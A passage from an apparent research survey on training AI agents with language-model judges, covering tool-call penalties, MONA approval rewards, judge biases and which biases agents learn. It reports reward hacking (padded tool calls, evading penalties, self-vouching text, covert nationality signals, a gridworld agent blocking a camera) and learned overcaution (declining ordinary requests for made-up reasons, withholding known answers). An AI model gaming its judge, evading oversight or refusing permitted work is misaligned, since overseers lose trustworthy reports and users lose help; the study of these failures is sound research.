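A designer can also subtract a penalty $c$ for every tool call. Suppose the two extra files in the illustration each take a separate call. At $c = 0.02$, the penalty for reading both is 0.04 and the chance of success rises by 0.10, so the agent should still read them. At $c = 0.06$, the penalty is 0.12, and the agent should not read them. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use a translation tool, makes the same objection to a flat penalty, which discourages calls as strongly for languages where the model needs the tool as for those where it doesn't.

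An agent can learn to make far too many tool calls if its reward doesn't penalize extra ones. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a chemistry agent for making the calls in a reference solution, without penalizing any others. The agent averaged 18.33 calls on questions that needed an average of 3.15. About half of its calls were repeats, and 97% of its runs ended without an answer. When the reward also counted how many of the agent's calls were correct, the average came within 0.1 of the number needed. A program computed these rewards, but a language-model judge that favors apparent effort could create a similar incentive.

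A cost can also push the agent to the opposite extreme. In *CARE-PO*, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted toward making no calls at all. Several methods try to charge only for waste:

- *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows half as many calls again as the reference solution needs, so a four-call task has two free extra calls.
- *SAAS* (2026) charges for searches beyond the fewest that any correct run in the group needed, or for every search if the question needs none.
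- *LexiHorizon* (2026) pays a small bonus for calls, but only in proportion to the quality of the answer, and the bonus stops growing at 30 calls.

The CARE-PO method sets a budget of calls for each task before training and measures cost as

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{\text{budget}} + (1 - \text{share of needed evidence found})$$

With a budget of four, an agent that finds all the evidence in five calls, one of them a repeat, has a cost of 6/4, or 1.5. An agent that guesses correctly with no calls still has a cost of 1, no lower than that of an agent that finds everything within budget. On GAIA, Ye and colleagues report more success with fewer calls in five of six settings. On four other sets of questions, however, their 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls but lost accuracy.

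SAAS, LexiHorizon and CARE-PO all use the final answer or totals for the whole run, so a designer can't put them into an approval reward. Under MONA, that leaves a small penalty per call in the immediate reward, plus an extra penalty when the record already contains the same call and nothing relevant has changed since. MONA also removes one reason to prolong a run. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting adds up the ratings, so ten steps rated 0.5 earn 5 points, while four steps rated 0.9 earn 3.6.

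An agent could still avoid the penalties by changing a word in a repeated query or by putting ten searches into one script that counts as a single call. It could also drop a useful check if the check would add less to the judge's score than the penalty would subtract.

### Rating only the change in program state

The designer can instead show the judge the task and the program before and after the proposed edit. The change to the files is the action itself, and test results are still hidden, so the judge gains no hindsight. The judge also doesn't see the explanation or the number of earlier searches, so neither can raise the rating. Standard programming tools can strip comments and unused functions before the judge sees the code, which would remove two of the additions that Moon and colleagues tested.

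Code can still mislead judges when the agent's explanations are hidden. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) showed three recent judges only the issue and a patch, using patches from 35 versions of a coding agent. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents. Eight versions of a second agent showed the same trend, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Failed patches from stronger agents may be closer to correct, so the trend doesn't prove the judges were responding to polish. Adding the agent's closing message caused no detectable rise in false acceptances, which suggests that hiding explanations may bring little benefit for finished patches.

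Checking only the final state also misses how the agent reached it. In Li's customer-service data, one agent scored nine points higher on a reward based on the final database, but one judge rated the other agent higher because it penalised a procedural habit that the database didn't record. That is a judge error only if the procedure doesn't matter to the people who run the service.

This approach doesn't work for steps that only gather information, such as opening the discount file, because a judge that considers only program state would rate them no higher than doing nothing. For those steps, the judge needs a record of the information the agent already has and must assess whether the call is likely to add to it. An agent could still exploit either kind of rating by adding working features that nobody requested or by opening new files that have little to do with the task.

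## Rating unusual actions that work

A judge can also underrate a good action because few agents would take it. Suppose the agent in the shop example copies the project, deletes half of the discount rules from the copy and reruns the failing test. If the test now passes, the faulty rule is in the deleted half, and a few more rounds of halving will find it. A judge might still give this step a 3, because deleting working rules looks like damage.

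When a judge gives a low rating to an unusual action that works, it may be rating how sensible the action sounds, favouring text it finds predictable, or comparing the action with a standard way of debugging. It may also be right to be cautious if most unusual actions fail. There is little direct evidence on agent actions because researchers have mostly tested judges on chat answers, proofs and finished code.

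### Preference for familiar text

A common measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability a model gives to token $k$ after reading everything before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more predictable.

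In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and colleagues had eight models choose between chat answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Of the six models for which the researchers could calculate perplexity, four favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, most of the six treated their own answers and other models' answers alike.

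Panickssery and colleagues had linked self-preference to models recognising their own text, but the results of Wataoka and colleagues suggested that it comes from familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they couldn't calculate perplexity for it.

Later tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which would account for 9 to 16% of the variation. The judge still favored English over Chinese when the perplexity difference was held fixed. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words and found that common words tended to score higher. After the paper adjusted for common words being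 more positive, the effect remained in two to eight of the models, depending on the prompt.

Self-preference has also persisted in newer judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models predict whether programs would pass particular tests and compared the predictions with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and between 0.8 and 2.2 for the other ten. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it again when judging, so the cause need not be a preference for its own style.

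These studies measured extra credit for familiar work, not penalties for unusual actions. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so the two can have the same effect in training. For example, adding 0.1 to the reward for every familiar action produces the same advantages as subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every unfamiliar one.

### Correct work that departs from the standard solution

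*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence from research-level mathematics. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, four of them correct and five wrong. Four models rated each solution from 1 to 10. They also scored each solution by using it as an example while trying to solve related problems with known answers. The table shows how often correct solutions scored above the average of the wrong ones.

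| Model | Correct solutions on average, judged directly | Expert's solution, judged directly | Expert's solution, scored by its use on related problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.7% | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.7% | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.4% | 48.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.9% | 52.9% | 74.3% |

Three of the four judges did little better than chance at ranking the expert's solution above the average wrong one. Son and colleagues attribute this to the experts' style, which was often terse and reliant on intuition. Some expert solutions only sketched the argument or pointed to published results, so a judge could fairly have marked them down for missing steps. The last column suggests that the solutions still contained useful methods.

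A judge may also penalise work for differing from a reference solution in its prompt. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges deliberately false reference solutions to 1,151 physics questions. The average marking error rose from 4–12% of the available marks to 29–60%, and some correct answers received almost no marks. An agent's unusual action is a milder case, because it differs from a valid reference without contradicting it.

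Even without a reference answer, a judge may compare responses with its own answer and mark down valid ones that differ. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges solve each problem first and use their own answers as references. When a judge was confident in a wrong answer, it penalised correct ones.

Reference solutions can still help a judge. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared model grades for competition proofs with those of experts, who were told to credit valid alternative methods. On a scale from 0 to 7, OpenAI's o3 graded proofs 0.92 points too high on average when it saw only the proof. With reference solutions and a marking scheme, that bias almost disappeared, and the average size of its errors fell from 1.68 to 0.96 points. The published averages don't separate alternative proofs from standard ones, so grading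 may not have improved for unusual methods.

For agents, the concern about references has mostly been argued rather than measured. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, points out that rewarding only actions that match an expert's may penalise valid alternatives. It uses a step judge instead but doesn't report how that judge treats unusual actions. The nearest observed case is the customer-service judge that marked down a procedural habit that didn't affect Li's database reward. Benchmarks like *BabelJudge* can't reveal the problem because they treat the reference trajectory as the correct one in every comparison.

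The rating scale can also penalize useful actions. The *Web-Shepherd* prompt that scores actions from 1 to 5 assigns a 3 to a preparatory step that makes no immediate progress. *AgentPRM* (2025) gives the example of a web agent that has to leave the current page to log in before it can post a comment. A judge that follows the scale would give this necessary step a 3, and would give the halving trick a 3 at best.

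### How much caution is justified

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of unusual actions and 70% of usual ones work. For each action, the judge finds a piece of supporting evidence that is three times as likely to appear when the action will work as when it will fail. If $p$ is the share of such actions that work, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)}$$

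An unbiased judge would rate the unusual action 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, and the usual one 2.1/2.4, or about 0.88, even though the evidence for both is equally strong. If a judge instead gives them 0.45 and 0.90, the gap between the ratings grows from about 0.31 to 0.45, and only the extra 0.14 is bias.

The justified rating also depends on the agent. If training improves the agent until 60% of its unusual actions work, the formula gives 0.82. A judge that still gives 0.56 now underrates those actions by 0.26. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore calls for a reward of 0.8 to be right about 80% of the time, even as the agent's policy changes.

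### Testing for a penalty on rare actions

An auditor can separate bias from justified caution by comparing ratings with results.

1. Take states from recorded runs, and sample 100 actions at each state from a reference model that is neither the agent nor the judge. Group the actions that do the same thing. If 40 open the discount file and one halves the rules, their estimated probabilities are 0.40 and 0.01.
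2. Select common and rare actions, and give them explanations of similar length and tone, so that odd wording doesn't pass for an odd action.
3. Have the judge estimate each action's chance of leading to success, $J_i$, without seeing any results.
4. Estimate each action's true value, $v_i$, from repeated continuations.
5. Fit the rating error to the action's improbability:

$$J_i - v_i = a + b\,u_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad u_i = -\log p_i$$

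Here $p_i$ is the action's probability under the reference model. If $b$ is negative, the judge underrates rarer actions more. With an invented $b$ of −0.03, the judge would underrate the halving trick by about 0.11 more than it underrates opening the file.

The auditor has to include unusual actions that failed. Suppose the supporting evidence in the earlier example appears for 60% of the actions that work and 20% of those that fail. A perfectly calibrated judge would then give the unusual actions that work an average rating of 0.41 and the usual ones that work an average of 0.74. An auditor who looked only at successes would mistake this gap for bias, although the judge could not have known which unusual actions would succeed.

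Continuations by a weak agent can also hide a real bias. If that agent can't use what the halving trick reveals, $v_i$ will be too low, and the judge's low rating will look accurate. Generating the continuations with the agent that proposed the action, or a stronger one, reduces this problem.

### Move 37 and the cost of approval

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with the training method MONA, because an overseer has to see an action's value in advance to approve it.

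They accept that loss in return for plans the overseer understands. In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a baffling move that wins must have been good. In most other tasks, a baffling plan that earns a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer can't always tell which.

They also think MONA agents could still surpass humans, since evaluating a plan is easier than devising and executing it. The overseer could be a research team or a prediction market, whose forecasts can take far longer than a real-time rating. But a more powerful forecaster might approve a hack. In the loan task, traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designer never wanted nationality to count.

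The opposing concern is that the agent loses capability and stops exploring. Many training procedures balance reward against staying close to the starting policy, $\pi_0$. For a single step with fixed ratings, the policy that strikes the best balance is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{J(a)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the ratings change the policy more. Suppose the agent starts by choosing the unusual action 5% of the time and the usual one 95%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the justified ratings of 0.56 and 0.88, the unusual action's share falls to about 0.2%. With the biased ratings of 0.45 and 0.90, it falls to about 0.06%. Even justified caution nearly ends the exploration, and an action that the agent rarely tries produces few results that could correct the judge.

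There is some evidence that training on step ratings narrows how models approach mathematics. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that models trained this way drifted toward conservative analyses and short responses that escaped the rater's scrutiny, and still reached wrong answers.

Farquhar and colleagues measured a related trade-off in their camera gridworld. As they added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more future steps to do well, and looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. They could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. But the noise they added was random, and a consistent penalty on unusual actions could behave differently.

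Move 37 is a weak argument against MONA where the agent can fake its results, because we only know the move was brilliant from an outcome that AlphaGo couldn't fake. Where the designer has an equally reliable outcome, ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the capability that would be lost under MONA. But MONA's rationale applies only to plans that the overseer can't understand. The halving trick is easy to understand once someone explains it, so underrating it reduces the agent's capability without making the agent safer.

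### More judge effort and trial runs

Asking a judge to think longer or answer more times may repeat its bias. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a model that gave a flawed proof 7 points in all 16 attempts, while the human grade was 5. When the model argued separately for each possible grade and an algorithm chose among the arguments, the proof received a 5. A step judge could similarly argue, in separate conversations, that an unusual action will work and that it will fail. This suggestion rests on one example, in which the judge was too generous.

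Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. More reasoning effort made no difference in their test of instruction-following. A panel may help less with rating unusual actions if its members all learned the same standard solutions.

Giving judges new information looks more promising. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports on 26 factually correct answers that were missing from the reference lists. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. For web actions, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* found that a reward model chose better when it was also given a prediction of the page each action would lead to. Such predictions are compatible with MONA. But the benchmark labels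 only one action per state as preferred, so it can't show whether the predictions improved ratings of valid alternatives. The predictions may also be least accurate for unusual actions.

Trial continuations check an action's value most directly, but they take a lot of compute. They should be used for audits rather than approval, because using them for approval can bring back multi-step hacking. The auditor should pick rare actions at random, because testing only the ones the judge rates highly would miss those it underrates.

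An auditor could adapt Son and colleagues' second scoring method to check a whole technique at once, with less work. The auditor would plant known faults in other copies of the shop and see whether agents that have read about the halving trick find more of them than agents that haven't. The scoring method works best on tasks that agents often fail without help. On easier contest problems, where the solving model often succeeded whatever example it saw, GPT-OSS-20B picked a correct solution 93.5% of the time by direct judging and 85.6% of the time by this method.

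## Which judge biases an agent learns

A step judge may overrate padding, distrust unusual actions and favour whichever candidate comes first, but training doesn't turn all of these biases into behaviour. A bias becomes a general habit of the agent under four conditions:

1. The agent controls the feature. It decides how long its explanation is, but not where its action appears in a shuffled list.
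2. Its sampled actions vary in the feature. If every explanation is equally long, length can't earn one action more than another.
3. The judge rewards the feature consistently. A bonus that comes and goes at random averages out.
4. The habit carries over to new tasks. A phrase that the agent memorises for one bug won't affect how it handles the next one.

Because of the second condition, some biases matter less in training than in benchmarks. For example, if a judge gives extra credit to anything its own model family writes, this changes the ranking in a benchmark that compares different models. In training, one agent writes all the candidates, so they all get the same extra credit, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Only differences in familiarity between the agent's own samples still affect training.

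An accident in the MONA experiments illustrates the same condition. In the loan task, a monitor was supposed to penalise the agent for mentioning the applicant's nationality, but Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign by mistake, so the monitor rewarded such mentions. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still conveyed the nationality indirectly, without naming it. The researchers think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training, so the reward would have had few mentions to reinforce.

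### From a small rating advantage to a habit

The earlier formula for how ratings shift an agent's choices comes from maximising the average rating at a single step, minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,J(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the best policy a small increase in any action's probability must change the objective by the same amount, $\lambda$:

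$$J(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) = \lambda$$

Subtracting this equation for action $b$ from the one for action $a$ removes $\lambda$ and gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{\,(J(a)-J(b))/\beta}$$

Now suppose the two actions are equally good, but the judge rates the padded one 0.05 higher. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds of the padded action grow by a factor of $e^1$, or about 2.7. If $\beta$ is 0.01, they grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. An agent that padded 20% of its actions at the start would end up padding 40% of them in the first case and 97% in the second. With no penalty, it would eventually pad all of them.

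Raising $\beta$ slows the spread of padding, but it also slows real improvement, because $\beta$ divides all differences in ratings, whether they come from the judge's bias or from better actions.

The $J$ in the exponent is an action's average rating, so the effect of position cancels out. If two actions each come first half the time, the bonus for coming first raises both averages equally. Length and tone are part of the action, so their bonus is in every rating the action gets. Position could still matter if the agent influenced the order, for example by choosing file names in a pipeline that sorts candidates alphabetically by file name.

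The formula also suggests how quickly a habit spreads. Let $p$ be the share of actions that are padded and $d$ their average advantage in rating. As the penalty loosens and $1/\beta$ grows, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)} = p\,(1-p)\,d$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $d = 0.05$, the rate is 0.008. The rate is 160 times lower for a habit that appears in one action in 1,000. A rare exploit can therefore go unnoticed for most of a training run and then spread quickly.

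These figures assume that training uses the ratings as they are. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify a small bias just as it magnifies noise. If four of eight equally good actions are padded and the judge has no noise, the padded ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether the gap in ratings is 0.05 or 0.5. Noise weakens this effect. If it has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference in advantage for a gap of 0.05 falls from 2 to about 0.5.

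### What carries over to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested the fourth condition in 814 training runs. They trained two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The graders included an answer key, five judges roughly the same size as the trained models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 new ones for testing.

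Transfer here is a grader's effect on new questions divided by its effect on training questions. For example, on the training questions, one judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect transferred.

| What the grader accepted or rejected | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
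|---|---|
| Wrong answers chosen by a hidden, arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepted more than the others | 9% |
| Wrong answers that all the judges tended to accept | 26% |
| Correct answers that a strict judge rejected | 17–27% |
| Long answers | 67% |
| Correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

Exploits tied to a particular answer mostly did not transfer to new questions. The judge with the arbitrary rule accepted 83–85% of its model's wrong answers on training questions, but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The models memorised these answers through repeated exposure to the same questions. The first repeat of a question raised the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 12 percentage points, while 100 more training steps without extra repeats raised it by at most 3.

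Learning the correct answers to individual questions hardly helped the models on new questions either. Models graded against the answer key or by Sonnet corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than models trained on the majority vote of their own earlier samples.

The form of an answer transferred much better, because a model can reuse it on any question. In the most extreme case, a smaller model trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

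This suggests that if a judge happens to like an odd comment in one repository, the agent probably won't write similar comments in other repositories unless the judge likes them everywhere. The agent can, however, write longer explanations in any repository.

### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Of the judges' biases, those tied to the type of question transferred best. At their usual threshold, the judges accepted too many wrong answers to teach the models when to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The Qwen3.5 judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% probability of being correct, below the new threshold of 98%.

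Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and this judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, but for only 1% of the present-day capitals. It could still produce most of the answers it had withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused.

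To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 31% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all twelve were rejected. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the twelve verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

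The trained models distinguished between types of question more sharply than the judges did. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

The usual summary figures don't show this loss, because the judges changed which answers the models withheld but had little effect on how many. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6.

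An agent could stop taking a whole type of action in the same way. If a judge gives slightly low ratings to steps that delete code, the agent might abandon the halving trick, even where the judge would have approved it. Turning ratings into pass-or-fail rewards with a high cutoff would make this more likely, because a rating just below the cutoff counts as a full rejection.

Nobody has shown this for agents, and some features of the experiment may have contributed to the effect. The models could always decline to answer, and each setting had only two to six runs. A KL penalty also kept the models close to their starting point, and without it 22–94% of their answers to new questions changed. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests, but trained no models on that task because the judges' mistaken rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories.

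### Why a jury kept the shared doubts

A panel of judges can outvote an error that only one of them makes, but in this experiment the judges mostly made the same errors. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

A majority vote of five judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than any one of them did. But at the same strictness, it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the models trained on its verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

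Judges also tend to accept some of the same wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts on its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points.

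Judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which weren't used in the training, also accepted more of the model's wrong answers afterwards. A panel that required all three judges to agree accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. Training on the panel's verdicts didn't solve the problem either.

Zhou had kept the model from reasoning so that its accuracy would be low. When models of this family could reason step by step, they started at 76–88% accuracy. After training, the gap between their pass rate and accuracy was 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 points without reasoning. Agents that already do most tasks well may therefore have less to gain from this kind of exploit.

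### Convincing errors, length and tone

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on similar problems with eight different judges and no KL penalty. The weakest Qwen2.5 judge accepted 68% of the smaller model's answers to new problems before training and 100% after, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where it had started. Across twelve pairings of model and judge, training tended to fool a judge less if the judge had been better beforehand at telling right answers from wrong ones (a rank correlation of −0.69).

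One typical error was a neat solution with a wrong final sum. The ability to write such solutions carried over to new problems, unlike the single wrong answers in Yue and Vance's study. This is probably because a worked solution has a form that can be reused, such as tidy intermediate steps, while an answer of a few words has very little form to reuse.

In the one pairing for which Wang reports length, wrong answers that fooled the judge were about as long as those that didn't, averaging 186 tokens compared with 183. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter during training.

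Models do give longer answers when the grader rewards length. Yue and Vance built a grader that usually accepted wrong answers of five or more words, and the models trained on it gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The OLMo judge had a similar effect, although it wasn't built to favor long answers. On one dataset, Llama's answers grew from 15 characters to about 30. The added length wasn't just padding, because among the questions that Llama had previously got wrong and still answered, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% after training on the answer key.

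So an agent will probably learn to write at whatever length its judge scores highest. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges penalised padding, and training an agent with one of these judges could make its explanations too short.

Confident tone meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third when the judge prefers it. It would plausibly carry over as well, because it is part of an answer's form. But none of these training studies measured tone separately from the rest of the text. The closest result comes from a comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning judges, in which one model learned to praise its own work.

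### Reasoning judges as training rewards

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning judges, which write out an analysis before giving a score, with judges that give the score directly. They checked the results with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, a more trusted evaluator whose scores aren't used as the training reward. But gpt-oss-120b had also labelled the examples used to train the smaller judges, so it wasn't independent of them.

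Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained on general user requests, with a judge's scores from 0 to 9 as the reward. When the judge didn't reason, most of the models eventually got a 9 from it, but the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

When models were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then much faster, as one would expect when a rare exploit spreads. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In every one, the model declined an ordinary request for made-up reasons and added text vouching for its own response. The gold judge kept giving such outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote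 its instructions to target the pattern.

The exploit also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 chose this model's output over that of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. The two Qwen models in the study didn't reach that level. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are more than a year old, so current judges may be harder to fool this way.

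Agreement with the gold judge on fixed examples didn't predict which judges would work well in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge reached 87.8, but training on its ratings led to obvious reward hacking. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached only 85.9, but models trained on its ratings were rated highly by the gold judge.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to reason without showing it the gold judge's reasoning. Its agreement was nearly the same, at 85.1, but the models trained with it hacked the reward much as those trained with non-reasoning judges did. Copying the gold judge's reasoning therefore mattered more than reasoning itself. Perhaps the judge that copied this reasoning also picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a model that learned to exploit one could exploit the other, though the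 study doesn't test this. If this explanation is right, an auditor should choose a gold judge that had no part in training the step judge.

These models gave single responses, and they combined self-praise with other tricks, so the effect of tone alone is unknown. But an agent could praise itself in the same way in its rationale for every step, and MONA wouldn't remove the reward for doing so.

### When extra steps pay

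Rating bias can also change how many steps an agent takes, depending on how training combines the ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop agent has found the faulty discount rule. It can repair the rule now, which the judge rates 0.9 and which ends the run. Or it can reread the file, which the judge rates 0.5, and then repair the rule.

If training sums the ratings without discounting, rereading first earns 1.4 and repairing at once earns 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, rereading first still earns 1.31. MONA compares only the ratings of the two current actions, 0.5 for rereading and 0.9 for repairing, so the agent learns to repair at once.

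The rating scale is part of the problem. If the judge rated only how much an action improves future prospects, a pointless reread would score 0 and add nothing to a sum of ratings. But a small bias can restore the incentive to take pointless steps. If the judge gives each one 0.05 for looking careful, 20 of them add up to 1.0, which is more than the repair scores.

A designer could instead average the ratings over the run. Rereading first would then score 0.7, and repairing immediately would score 0.9. But averaging also discourages necessary steps with modest ratings, such as logging in before posting a comment.

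A MONA agent gains nothing by creating more chances to earn approval, but it can still learn to stall if the judge rates a pointless step above a useful one. If rereading gets 0.95 and the repair gets 0.9, the agent will learn to prefer rereading at every step.

The same difference affects claims that stay in the record. Suppose the agent writes at step 3 that it has checked every discount rule, and that claim raises the ratings of steps 4 to 10 by 0.05 each. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting credits step 3 with the extra 0.35. MONA credits step 3 only with what the claim adds to step 3's own rating.

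There is little direct evidence on which judge biases real agents learn. The language-model agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments took two steps, and only their gridworld agents took more. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* and *PRO-CUA* trained agents with step judges on longer tasks, but the first also kept the outcome reward and measured success, not bias. None of these experiments trained a language-model agent on approval alone over a long task and then checked which of the judge's biases it had learned.

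### Learned, predicted and unlikely biases

The table sorts the biases by the training evidence for them. Only the one about test coverage comes from ratings of an agent's steps.

| Bias in the judge | Does the agent learn it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts plausible but wrong work | Learned | Wang and Zhou, maths answers |
| Prefers longer answers | Learned | Yue and Vance, factual answers |
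| Doubts a whole type of question | Learned | Yue and Vance, factual answers |
| Credits text that vouches for itself | Learned, with other tricks | Liu and colleagues, replies to requests |
| Ignores test coverage | Learned with ordinary training but not with MONA | Farquhar and colleagues, two-step coding task |
| Prefers confident tone or penalises admitted doubt | Predicted | The agent controls its tone, and tone can vary between samples |
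| Credits extra searches and tool calls | Predicted | The agent controls them, and summed ratings add to the incentive |
| Prefers familiar wording | Predicted | Samples from one agent differ in how predictable they are |
| Penalises unusual actions | Predicted | It resembles doubt about a type of question |
| Prefers a position in a shuffled list | Unlikely | The agent can't choose its position |
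| Gives equal credit to everything from one model family | Unlikely | All the agent's samples get the same credit |
| Follows reviewers' notes that don't depend on the agent's actions | Unlikely | The agent can't influence the notes |
| Misjudges one particular task | Unlikely to spread | The agent may memorise the error, but only for that task |

An entry can change category if the setup changes. For example, the agent can begin to influence reviewers' notes once a model writes them from the agent's own summaries.

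The penalty on unusual actions may be the hardest bias to reverse after training. In the earlier example, biased ratings cut the unusual action's share from 5% to about 0.06%. If the designer corrected the judge, the action would recover slowly because the agent would rarely try it. By the formula for the spread of a habit, the same rating advantage would raise the action's share about 80 times more slowly than when its share was 5%.

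## Rubrics and checklists under training pressure

A single overall rating doesn't show how much of the score came from a better action and how much from a longer or more confident explanation. With a rubric, the judge scores written criteria one by one. A checklist is a rubric of yes-or-no items, so a confident tone raises the score only if it changes the judge's answer to an item. But training still reinforces whatever raises the total, so the agent can learn to exploit loosely worded items and the judge's mistakes in applying them.

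### From item scores to a reward

The total is usually a weighted share of the items met:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks item $i$ as met and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the item's weight. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) scores code patches this way, with weights from 1 for a desirable feature to 3 for an essential one.

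Suppose the shop agent finds that a seasonal discount has expired and can make one of two edits. The first removes the discount from the three functions that use it, which changes 14 lines. The second adds one line that returns 95 whenever the total comes to 90. A judge scores both with an invented rubric.

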